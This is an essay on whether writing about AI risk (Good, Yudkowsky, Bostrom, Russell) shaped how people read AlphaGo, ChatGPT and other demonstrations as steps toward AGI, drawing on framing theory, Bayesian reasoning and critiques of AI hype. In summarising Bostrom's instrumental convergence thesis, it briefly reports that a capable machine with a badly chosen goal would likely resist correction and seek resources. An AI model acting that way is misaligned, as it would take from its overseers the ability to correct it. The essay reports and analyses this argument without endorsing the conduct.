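# Did arguments about AI risk lead people to read AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI?

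## The claim and its rivals

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a human can do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies say they aim to build it, and people who write about them disagree about why that aim has attracted so much money and talent. Some credit public demonstrations of AI systems, above all the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Others credit or blame writers who warned that superintelligent machines could wipe out humanity and so made the idea of such machines familiar. A third view is that the warnings came first and led people to see AlphaGo as a step toward AGI, when they would otherwise have seen only a good Go program.

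In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. Within days, commentators disagreed about whether the win was a step toward AGI. That week the computer scientist Michael Littman argued in Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* that once people can specify a goal precisely, a streamlined device will beat a general intellect at it. He put AlphaGo in the same category as hoes, which dig better than hands, and computers that have memorised 13 trillion digits of pi, against a human record of 70,000.

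Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute devoted to the dangers of superintelligence, drew a different lesson from AlphaGo's games against Lee. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning and ignores the margin, so professional players thought the boards looked even in games that Lee was probably already losing. While the third game was still under way, Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, offered this as a small illustration of how people facing something smarter than themselves might not notice that they had lost until the end. He compared the program to a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a machine that pursues a trivial goal at everyone's expense. He also noted that DeepMind had needed only five months to get from its October program to this one, and took that as a rough preview of how more general AI might jump in ability. He did not claim that AlphaGo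 was general, and after Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky added a note conceding that AlphaGo's loss undid part of what he had written.

### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary. Fortune (2025) defines it as AI with human-level or superhuman capabilities, while *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) defines it as systems that perform well across a wide range of tasks, as humans do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Risk arguments are writings and talks that claim people could build AGI or superintelligence and that the result could be catastrophic.

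A *demonstration* is a public display of what an AI system can do, such as a match, a product release or a published proof. People give a demonstration an *AGI reading* when they see it as evidence of progress toward AGI, and a *narrow reading* when, like Littman, they see it as a tool, product or stunt confined to its own task.

People can read a demonstration as a step toward AGI without fearing AI or knowing the arguments about its risks. In Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch suggested that AlphaGo's ability to improve by playing against itself might be "the beating heart of any intelligent system". He gave technical reasons, that the program ran on ordinary processors and that nobody yet knew where its improvement would stop, and cited no writing about AI risk. A commentator in The Conversation took an intermediate view, stressing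 that most of AlphaGo's learning components were general-purpose and would turn up in self-driving cars and digital assistants, but denying that such technology threatened humanity.

Five systems come up repeatedly in the dispute. Deep Blue was IBM's special-purpose chess computer, which examined 200 million positions a second and beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo combined a search through possible Go moves with neural networks trained first on human games and then on millions of games against themselves. OpenAI's Dota 2 bot played a fast multiplayer video game. A one-against-one version beat a leading professional in August 2017, and a five-player version beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, answers questions and writes text on almost any subject. GPT-4 is a stronger language model that OpenAI released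 in March 2023 and put into the paid version of ChatGPT.

### Risk writing before ChatGPT

The arguments are much older than the companies. The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) starts in 1863 with Samuel Butler, who wanted people to destroy every machine before machines became the superior race. Alan Turing said in 1951 that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas had no single inventor and grew gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades.

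I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its best-known form in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave out his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" and his opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

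According to Barrat, Good told an interviewer in 1996 that neural networks had moved him to write the essay, and IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, a network that learned to recognise simple visual patterns. Muehlhauser's timeline has Good writing of an "explosion" in 1959, but in a paper titled "Speculations on perceptrons and other automata", so the Perceptron still came before his argument. Good's argument was thus partly a response to a demonstration, which makes it harder to treat arguments and demonstrations as wholly separate causes.

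Yudkowsky took up the subject around 2000, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he set out how one might design a benevolent mind and how it would differ from a human one. He later warned, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), that people overrate how well they understand AI and so misjudge its dangers. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, attributed the danger to indifference, because a superintelligence may have other uses for the scarce resources humans need. They doubted that a restrictive global treaty could be enforced, and said their institute's main approach was to promote the development of AI with stable, benevolent motives. That paper, like Good's, could leave a reader more eager to build AGI.

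The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the case for AI risk to a wide audience. Swoboda and colleagues summarise its central step, the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that staying in operation and acquiring resources will help a machine achieve whatever it ultimately aims at, so a capable machine with a badly chosen goal is likely to resist correction. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, the charity evaluator GiveWell called the book the most detailed argument for the risk it describes, but did not endorse all of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a machine which pursues a fixed objective will give us what we literally asked for, as the gods did King Midas, and that designers should leave machines uncertain about what people want. Russell's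 book appeared three years after AlphaGo's match, so it could only have influenced how people read later systems.

### Three accounts of how AGI became a goal

On the *demonstration account*, people saw AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI because of what the systems could do. Swoboda and colleagues defend a version of this account in reply to critics who say that talk of extinction inflates hype and investment. They agree that funding for generative AI soared, nearly octupling from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that talk of risk caused the rise, and suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the faster development that followed made people worry. Their reply covers only the period after ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't explain why a company that wanted AGI existed in 2022 to release it.

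The *argument account* is strongest for that earlier period. In Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres traces DeepMind to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2006. Two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, spoke there in 2010. Hassabis then approached the investor Peter Thiel, who had also co-founded the summit, and Thiel invested $1.85 million. Torres thinks it plausible that without the "doomers" there would be no race to build AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long thought forecasts of imminent AGI far too early, similarly complains in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who cried that AGI was near wanted to slow AI down but sped it up instead.

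The dates support Torres's claim, since AlphaGo did not exist in 2010 and could not have impressed Thiel. But they don't show which ideas did impress him. Ray Kurzweil, the summit's third co-founder, was an optimist about superintelligence, and the speakers covered the promises of AGI as well as the perils. Thiel's investment is good evidence that a community of people who took AGI seriously mattered, but weaker evidence that the warnings in particular did.

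The *complementary account* holds that arguments and demonstrations strengthened each other, so that their joint effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. Someone who had read Bostrom but never seen an impressive AI system might dismiss his argument as science fiction, while someone who had seen AlphaGo but never read Bostrom might see only a strong Go program. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj describes something like the first case. He recalls that the idea of a machine takeover still felt fanciful around the time of AlphaGo, and that the systems of the following years changed that. His recollection suggests that the demonstrations had to be quite impressive before the arguments took hold, which also fits the demonstration account.

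People can mean very different things by the complementary account, and it comes in three strengths.

The *weak form* of the claim is that the arguments supplied vocabulary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that AI was already making scientists two or three times more productive, and called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", as Fortune (2025) reported. The phrase belongs to the tradition that Good began. Altman also acknowledged that faster scientists are not the same thing as a system rewriting its own code. He might have been just as excited about the productivity gains without the phrase, in which case the risk writers gave him little more than a way of talking about them.

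The *middle form* of the claim is that the arguments changed what observers concluded. If two people with the same technical knowledge watch the same match, the one who knows the arguments comes away expecting AGI sooner or thinking it more dangerous. It takes some care to tell this apart from the weak form. In *The Machine Wins 4-1*, the futurist Prisco (2016) wrote that AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game, which an expert had called inhuman, reminded him of the superintelligent AIs in Bostrom's book. He then distinguished superintelligence within Go from general superintelligence, and said he expected real thinking machines to arrive much more slowly than enthusiasts hoped. The book gave him an image for the move, but there is little sign that it changed his forecast.

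In its *strong form*, the claim is that the arguments changed where money and careers went by changing what people saw in the demonstrations. Thiel's investment came more than five years before AlphaGo's match with Lee, so it supports the argument account but isn't evidence of how anyone read a demonstration. Evidence for the strong form would be an investor or researcher who knew the arguments, saw a system perform, read it as a step toward AGI and acted for that reason. Knowing who in industry had read Bostrom is therefore only part of the evidence needed.

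### Other places the AGI reading could come from

Any prior idea that observers brought to AlphaGo could have come from science fiction rather than from writing about AI risk. In Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, robots exterminate humanity, and in Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, a self-improving computer seizes the planet. In 2016 a commentator on Northern Public Radio asked whether AlphaGo was the robot apocalypse that countless stories had foretold, and Prisco began his essay with a 1962 short story about a chess tournament before discussing Bostrom. *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in Noema, likewise traces today's talk of superintelligence back to Isaac Asimov's robots and the computer HAL 9000.

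Optimistic writing may also have led people to read AI demonstrations as steps toward AGI. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) presented superhuman AI mainly as good news, and its readers had as much reason as Bostrom's to look for milestones. A week after the match, Rostcheck (2016) asked in *AlphaGo*, published on a website devoted to the singularity, whether DeepMind had "just solved intelligence".

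People may also have learned to read demonstrations as steps toward AGI from the laboratories. DeepMind's founders set out in 2010 to build AGI, and a journalist who knew this hardly needed Bostrom to connect AlphaGo with it. The companies have since become more explicit. AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy group, quotes Altman as "confident we know how to build AGI", and researchers at the AI Now Institute argue that such talk lends AI "a veneer of inevitability". Some founders had absorbed the risk arguments, so the two explanations overlap, but an audience can pick up this reading from a company's announcements without having read those arguments.

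### What the hypothesis predicts

If the arguments did change how people read demonstrations, two things should follow.

If the hypothesis is right, people who knew the arguments should read the same demonstration differently from people who did not. On the demonstration account, the two groups should read it much alike once they understand the system equally well. Koch's essay is weak evidence against the hypothesis, and so is a comment on the forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's ideas were widely known. The commenter, writing in an early 2016 thread about *AlphaGo*, objected that Yudkowsky's case for the program's importance "proves too much", since one could have made the same case when computers mastered checkers or chess. A difference between the groups would not by itself prove the hypothesis, because people who already expected AGI were more likely to pick up Bostrom's book. A fair comparison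 has to account for what they believed before they read it.

The hypothesis also predicts that people read demonstrations narrowly before the arguments spread. Deep Blue is the obvious test, but it is hard to interpret because Deep Blue really was narrower than AlphaGo. As Koch notes, its programmers wrote its rules for judging a position by hand, and IBM retired it soon after the match without any practical spin-off. If observers in 1997 saw only a chess machine, the reason may be that they judged it accurately, not that they hadn't met the arguments.

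An older case is harder for the hypothesis to explain. The journalist Darrach (1970) told general readers that the brain of Shaky, a wheeled robot, "demonstrates that machines can think". He quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him, but Darrach's own sentence about Shaky is still an AGI reading. He wrote it when Good's essay was five years old and little known outside the field.

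## How earlier arguments can change what a demonstration shows

Darrach saw a robot on wheels and concluded that machines can think. He must have relied partly on ideas he already had, because nobody can tell from a robot's movements alone what they are a step toward. The complementary account requires observers to draw on their own ideas in this way, and scholars had described this process long before AlphaGo.

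### Frames and theories

The sociologist Erving Goffman gave the best-known description of framing in *Frame Analysis* (1974). He asked how people decide what is going on in a "strip", meaning any slice of ongoing activity. Davis (1975, *Review Symposium*) explained that Goffman's "frames" are the principles that organise events and people's involvement in them. Davis gave the example of a death that the police attribute to a heart attack and a detective attributes to murder. Both accept that someone has died, but they disagree about what kind of event the death was.

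Littman and Yudkowsky disagreed about AlphaGo in much the same way. Both accepted that the program was beating Lee, but Littman saw it as a tool, while Yudkowsky saw the match as a preview of losing to something smarter.

Goffman also described how people build one frame on top of another. In "keying", they model an activity on one that already has a meaning, and everyone involved knows that it has become something else. Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, includes contests among the examples. Go is in this sense a keyed fight over territory, and DeepMind added another layer in Seoul by staging a game to show what its software could do. A spectator could attend to the stones, the contest between a man and a machine, or the company's display. Under the AGI reading, the match is also an episode in the history of machine intelligence, but a spectator could follow every move without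 adopting that reading.

In "fabrication", by contrast, one party deliberately gives another a false belief about what is going on. Wolfgang von Kempelen did this in the eighteenth century when he exhibited the Turk, a chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside. DeepMind did not deceive people this way, since AlphaGo chose its own moves. But some critics of AI warnings accuse AI companies of something close to fabrication.

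Davis complained that Goffman was sometimes unclear about whether frames organise people's experience of events or the events themselves. DeepMind's founders already wanted AGI when they set out to master Go, so the idea of AGI may have helped to bring about the AlphaGo match. It may also have affected how spectators interpreted the match, but evidence about the founders' motives doesn't show whether it did.

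In *Framing* (1993), the communication scholar Robert Entman defined the term more narrowly, so that researchers could look for frames in a text. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular view. A complete frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgment and a remedy. In his example, the Cold War frame in American news presented certain foreign civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

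Someone who applied a complete risk frame to AlphaGo would see the match as a sign that people are building machines they can't follow, blame programs that pursue a goal with no regard for anything else, judge the builders reckless, and recommend research on control or a slower pace. Few commentators took all four steps, and Entman noted that many frames don't include them all. Yudkowsky's posts were still selective. He emphasized AlphaGo's indifference to its margin of victory and the speed of its improvement, while Littman emphasized the precisely specified goal, and each passed over the features that mattered most to the other.

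Entman illustrated the power of this kind of selection with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants imagined a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people and chose between two programmes to fight it. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the same certain option, now worded as 400 people dying. Both versions gave the same information, so the wording must explain the reversal.

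AlphaGo's audiences differed in more than framing. Someone who had read Bostrom had taken in an argument with premises a reader could check, not just a different description of the same facts. If that person drew a bigger conclusion from the match, the cause could be framing, or it could be that the argument had already persuaded them.

Entman also located frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the surrounding culture. A reader can be struck by a single passing mention that fits their existing beliefs, yet miss a theme that the writer repeats throughout. Bostrom's reader might read a long newspaper report on Lee's nerves and the mood in Seoul and remember only the sentence about the program training against itself. Finding a frame in a text, for example by counting mentions of killer robots in the 2016 coverage, therefore doesn't prove that readers adopted it.

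In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson made the more radical claim that observation already depends on theory. He imagined the astronomers Johannes Kepler and Tycho Brahe watching the dawn together. Brahe, who thinks the earth stands still, sees the sun climb, while Kepler, who thinks the sun stands still, sees the horizon turn away from it. Hanson also distinguished seeing something *as* a certain thing from seeing *that* certain things are true of it. In his example, seeing an object as a glass is partly seeing that it would break if it fell on a stone floor.

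Hanson's point also applies to AlphaGo's move 37. A beginner sees a black stone. A professional sees a stone on an unconventional line, and an engineer sees that a network trained against itself rated the move highly when human players would not. In his view, none of them can set their knowledge aside and return to a neutral description. A reader of Good or Bostrom might see that the same training method could work elsewhere. Theory would be part of that observation, not a bias that rewriting the news story could remove.

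Hanson's point still allows some readings to be better than others. Kepler was right about the sun, and later evidence could show it. Observers can also revise the theories they start with, as Yudkowsky did with part of his account when AlphaGo lost the fourth game.

### How much difference a starting belief makes

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how large the effect of earlier beliefs could be. It works with odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. A person multiplies the odds they gave a hypothesis beforehand by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false:

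odds after = odds before × P(demonstration, if AGI is near) ÷ P(demonstration, if AGI is not near)

To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a demonstration has a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is within twenty years and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so seeing the demonstration triples a reader's odds that AGI is within twenty years. A reader who started at 1% moves from odds of 1:99 to 3:99, or about 3%. A reader who started at 20% moves from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%.

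Both readers interpreted the demonstration the same way, since each tripled their odds. But the first can reasonably go on ignoring AGI, while the second now thinks it nearly as likely as not, so an interviewer who met them the next day might conclude that they had interpreted it differently. If risk arguments had put the second reader at 20%, the arguments had their whole effect before the demonstration.

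Arguments can also change the likelihood ratio. Someone who sees only a Go program may think it was equally likely to appear whether or not AGI was near. Their ratio is then 1, and their estimate stays the same, even if it started at 20%. Another reader might take Littman's point about streamlined devices to mean that companies will find specialised tools good enough and lose interest in general ones. That reader's ratio would be below 1, and the match would make AGI seem less likely.

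| Invented reader | Before | Likelihood ratio | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts AGI, sees general progress | 1% | 3 | about 3% |
| Takes AGI seriously, sees general progress | 20% | 3 | about 43% |
| Doubts AGI, sees only a Go program | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| Takes AGI seriously, sees only a Go program | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| Takes AGI seriously, sees proof that narrow tools suffice | 20% | 1/2 | about 11% |
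| Has never considered AGI | none | none | none |

People reason from a short description of the match, whereas an ideal reasoner would take account of everything about it, whichever feature a commentator had made salient. "A computer won at Go" and "a program got much better in five months by playing itself" are both true of AlphaGo, but they may deserve different ratios. Entman's selection can therefore affect which description people reason from, and so which ratio they use.

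Focusing on particular features of a demonstration can make a reader's estimate better or worse. A program that maximises its chance of winning will ignore its margin of victory whether AGI is twenty years away or two hundred, so Yudkowsky's observation about the margin should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The five-month improvement may be better evidence, if such fast progress would be less likely in a world where AGI was far off.

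The risk writers weren't the only people who could raise the ratio. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" invites people to project human qualities onto algorithms, and so to mistake a superb performance on some tasks for a prelude to general humanlike intelligence. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) similarly traces the misperceptions behind AI hype to anthropomorphic language. On either view, a spectator who had heard for years that computers "learn" and "think" could arrive at a high ratio even without Bostrom's arguments.

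Researchers could tell the two routes apart by asking people for a probability before and after a demonstration and comparing the odds. If the arguments affect only people's earlier beliefs, those who have read them and those who haven't should multiply their odds by about the same factor. If the arguments change how people read the demonstration, those who have read them should multiply their odds by more. Comparing percentage points would mislead, because the invented readers above gained 2 points and 23 points even though they read the demonstration the same way. The method would be hard to use, because few people can say whether they think something is 1% or 3% likely.

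Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among hypotheses a person already has, so it applies to a reader who gives AGI a tiny probability but not to one who has never considered it. Someone who is certain that AGI is impossible stays at zero whatever a machine does, whereas someone who has never thought about AGI can still take up the idea. Bayes' rule doesn't settle how much probability they should then give it. The risk writers' most important contribution may therefore have been to introduce readers to the possibility of AGI, more than to estimate its probability. But Čapek, Kurzweil and DeepMind's founders offered the same possibility, so it is hard to credit the risk writers alone.

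### Argument first or demonstration first

An ideal reasoner would reach the same conclusion whether the argument or the demonstration came first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reading Bostrom takes someone from 1% to 20%, which multiplies their odds by about 25. If AlphaGo then triples their odds, they end at 43%. If they see AlphaGo first and read Bostrom a year later, they go from 1% to 3% and then to 43%.

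The order matters in practice for two reasons. First, people remember an event as they described it at the time, so a spectator who saw AlphaGo as a board-game result may never reconsider it after reading Bostrom. Entman's definition of salience includes being memorable. Second, people act between seeing the demonstration and reading the argument. In that year, the person at 3% has no reason to change careers, while the person at 43% may have a strong one. The strong form of the complementary account depends on this second reason, because it concerns what people did soon after a demonstration.

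A demonstration can also make a person find an argument they had heard and set aside more believable. An argument for AI risk needs at least two claims: that people will build very capable machines fairly soon, and that such machines would be dangerous. Imagine a reader who gives the first claim a 5% chance and, supposing it true, gives the second 30%. They put the danger at 1.5% and set the argument aside. A demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 3 for the first claim raises that claim to about 14% and the estimate of the danger to about 4%, even though the argument is unchanged and the reader has learned nothing new about whether capable machines would be dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, changed his mind about the risks after ChatGPT, so someone who looked only at his later beliefs might credit the arguments with a change that was partly due to ChatGPT.

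### Warnings that work as advertisements

Critics of the AI industry argue that warnings about AI risk serve as marketing, a separate effect that doesn't require anyone to interpret a demonstration. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, resigned and accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely feared it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was no marketing stunt. Within about a month, three critics had argued that such warnings serve as marketing.

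A warning that AI could destroy humanity implies that AI is, or soon will be, extraordinarily powerful. A listener can accept the implied power while discounting the catastrophe, perhaps because it seems remote or because they assume someone will prevent it. The warning then works as a claim about how good the product is. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails". Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, points out that prominent people signed a similar warning in March 2023, an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and that investors went on to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

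That sequence fits the mechanism but is weak evidence for it, since investors had many other reasons to spend. Serazio's own research also suggests a limit. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found that they emphasized themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies advertising to households apparently prefer to show AI helping with everyday activities, such as a book club. If fear of extinction helps sell AI, it probably does so more with investors and governments, who care about how powerful the technology will become.

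The critics took the word "criti-hype" from the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, who coined it for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype", according to Richard Seymour's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Jacobin, 2026). Someone who writes criti-hype takes a company's boasts at face value, objects to the consequences, and so spreads the boasts to people who would have ignored an advertisement. Vinsel also had other technologies in mind. *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a Vice podcast episode with him, lists social media and biogenetics alongside AI.

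Criti-hype is a kind of hype, and *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* adopts a definition under which hype misrepresents and inflates what AI can do. So the charge is that the warnings both raise interest in AI and overstate its power. They could do the first without the second. If a laboratory really were close to superintelligence, an employee who said so would probably attract investors without exaggerating. Seymour defends the second part of the charge by criticising how researchers use the word "goal". He argues that they use it as a convenient way to describe a language model's regular behaviour, then slip into treating the goal as a real cause inside the machine that can generate further goals, such as staying switched on. If he is right, the fear rests on a confusion. Whether he is right depends on how the machines work, not on the share prices of AI companies.

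Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why excitement about AGI has outlasted most technology fads. Ordinary hype forms around a product, peaks, and ends in disappointment when the product falls short. "Deep hype" forms around promises of a transformed civilisation at some undefined date. These promises are nearly impossible to check, so companies and investors can sustain attention and funding for years. On this account, exaggerated dangers sustain the hype as exaggerated benefits do, by making AGI seem urgent and inevitable. Belsunces Gonçalves borrows the phrase "wishful worries" for imagined threats that draw attention away from current ones and let technology leaders present themselves as guardians of the future.

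Unlike most of the critics, Belsunces Gonçalves gives demonstrations a definite role, arguing that the AGI story gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI. In 2020, for example, OpenAI researchers reported that larger models perform better, and ChatGPT's later success seemed to many people to confirm both that finding and the AGI story. This is close to the complementary account, though Belsunces Gonçalves thinks the resulting belief was mistaken.

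The claim that nobody can check the promises is too strong, however. Belsunces Gonçalves cites several forecasts, including one from 2011 in which Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, gave even odds of AGI by 2028. A single outcome can't prove one person's even odds wrong, but a long record of dated forecasts can be scored. The paper also relies on public statements by executives, investors and writers, which show what the speakers promised but not which promises investors believed.

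The AI Now Institute compares the effect to the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Its researchers argue that people who warn of extinction, by pointing at the systems they oppose, lead others to see an AI dystopia in the present, and so encourage adoption and strengthen the industry. They quote OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which called the possible benefits and damage of human-level AI equally hard to imagine, as a sign that enthusiasts and alarmists reinforce the same picture of AI. They also think the warnings have narrowed political debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. Entman described a similar narrowing in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, when news coverage presented the options as war now or sanctions followed by war, and left out negotiation.

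The institute's boldest claim is that the most vocal people warning about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It supports this by citing a magazine interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. The interview shows that Hinton was frightened, but not that anyone bought more AI as a result. To argue that the talk of AGI is inflated, the institute cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the survey is weak evidence about whether warnings made in 2026 are exaggerated.

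### Sincere warnings and deliberate promotion

The critics disagree about motives. Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, comes closest to accusing the industry of a deliberate strategy. The essay's title says that companies want the public to believe in the danger so that they can fill their pockets, and its subtitle says that the stories generate press and impress potential investors. This would be close to Goffman's fabrication, since the speakers would know something about their purpose that the audience did not. Coxon doesn't fit this account well. He gave up his job and told the public that his former employer was behaving recklessly, so he seems unlikely to have been promoting the company.

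Seymour grants that Coxon means what he says, as does Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and put the chance of AI-driven extinction within a decade above 10%. But he thinks their warnings still promote the industry, because the speakers are also saying that their own work matters more than anything else. Serazio likewise calls the warnings part of the sale "intentional or not". On this account, the speaker and the audience both see AI as immensely powerful, and the speaker's fear makes that view more convincing without any deception.

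Sincere belief that AI is dangerous can also lead people to build it, without any advertising. Seymour recounts that OpenAI was founded in 2015 partly out of fear of dangerous AI, as a rival to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. The founders reasoned that if careful people didn't build the technology, careless ones would. An investor who responds to the sales pitch has to look past the danger, while a founder who responds to this argument has to take it seriously, so evidence of one response is not evidence of the other.

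Some cases do look like commercial use of the fear, whatever the speaker believed. Belsunces Gonçalves points to Worldcoin, another of Altman's ventures, which offers an identity and payment system for a world that AI has transformed, so Altman sells both the problem and a remedy. O'Shaughnessy describes Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, in which he proposed licences for AI but added that they were "not for what these models are capable of today". Senators praised his frankness, and he brushed aside questions about privacy and copyright in the products he was already selling. OpenAI benefited there from a lighter burden on its existing products, not from investment. Altman might have given the same testimony if he was entirely sincere, so the testimony alone can't show whether he was.

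A researcher's motive for warning about AI hardly matters for the causal question, since a frightened researcher and a cynical one could have the same effect on an investor. Motive matters a great deal for blame, because a person who warns in good faith and is believed for the wrong reasons has made at most a mistake about the consequences.

### The reply to the critics

Swoboda and colleagues reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial, which held that doomsday talk fuels a race between nations and helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening calls for regulation. They object that nobody has shown that this talk caused the investment, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also point out that warnings about AI need not portray an all-powerful machine. Some researchers worry that people will use existing language models and biological design tools to make weapons, and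 a warning about that threat to life does little to promote superintelligence.

They also argue that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy firms did, and that a company that stressed catastrophe would invite regulation. They cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to the authorities. A company that wanted to use fear as publicity would have little reason to stop such reports, although it might want to control who spoke and when.

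The comparison with tobacco is less helpful than it looks. A tobacco company gains nothing by admitting that cigarettes are harmful, because a deadlier cigarette isn't a better one. But a machine that could outwit humanity would have to be extremely clever, and AI companies sell cleverness. The critics' mechanism depends on this difference.

The objection about missing evidence is sound, but it applies to both sides. Swoboda and colleagues show that investment rose after ChatGPT and offer a plausible reason. They don't test the complementary account's prediction that investors who knew the risk arguments reacted more strongly to ChatGPT than those who didn't. Their explanation could also be correct but leave out a feedback loop in which ChatGPT caused worry, the worry led to warnings, and the warnings brought in more money.

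One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. The institute has an interest in showing that such letters don't help the companies they criticise. The other authors are university academics, most of them philosophers, and readers can check the reasoning, so Uuk's affiliation is a reason to examine the argument more closely, not to dismiss it. AI Now's researchers want public attention on the present harms of AI, which gives them an interest in the opposite conclusion.

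Better evidence could distinguish between the two positions. If warnings work as advertisements, investment in AI companies should rise after prominent warnings that don't coincide with a new product. If Swoboda and colleagues are right, investment should rise after product releases, whether or not anyone has issued a warning. The spring of 2023 can't settle the question, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that the pause letter appeared, and anyone investing in April had just seen both. Coxon's resignation is a better test, though investors could also see the progress he was reacting to.

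Experimenters could avoid that problem by giving some people a warning about extinction, others plain praise of the same system's abilities, and others nothing, then asking each group how powerful they think AI is and whether they would invest in it. Only a difference between the first two groups would show that warnings promote AI better than praise does. Investors' memos would be more direct evidence if any of them gave the danger as a reason to invest. To show that the promotion was deliberate, someone would have to find messages in which executives planned their warnings with investors in mind.

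## What founders and investors wrote at the time

Two American lawsuits have made private messages from founders and investors public. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX and co-founded OpenAI, sued Sam Altman and the company, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but by then each side had published emails and texts going back to 2015. The US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google also made public a 2019 email about why Microsoft should invest in OpenAI.

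These messages are better evidence of what people thought of a demonstration when they saw it than anything the same people say today. Someone who explains in 2026 why they backed OpenAI knows what happened afterward, and can easily come to believe that they expected it. The messages also preserve predictions that turned out to be wrong. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years, a prediction he would probably leave out if he were recalling his views now. He also thought that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment might produce AGI, given the right algorithm.

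But lawyers chose which messages the public would see, and some passages are redacted. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, went through more than 200 of the documents and warned that Musk's side had picked them to support his claims. One is a March 2018 email in which Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew that it was planning a commercial arm. OpenAI (2024) published a rival selection to show that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company. Both sides were arguing about OpenAI's legal structure and had no reason to look for messages about AlphaGo, so its absence from most of the emails doesn't show that the founders ignored it.

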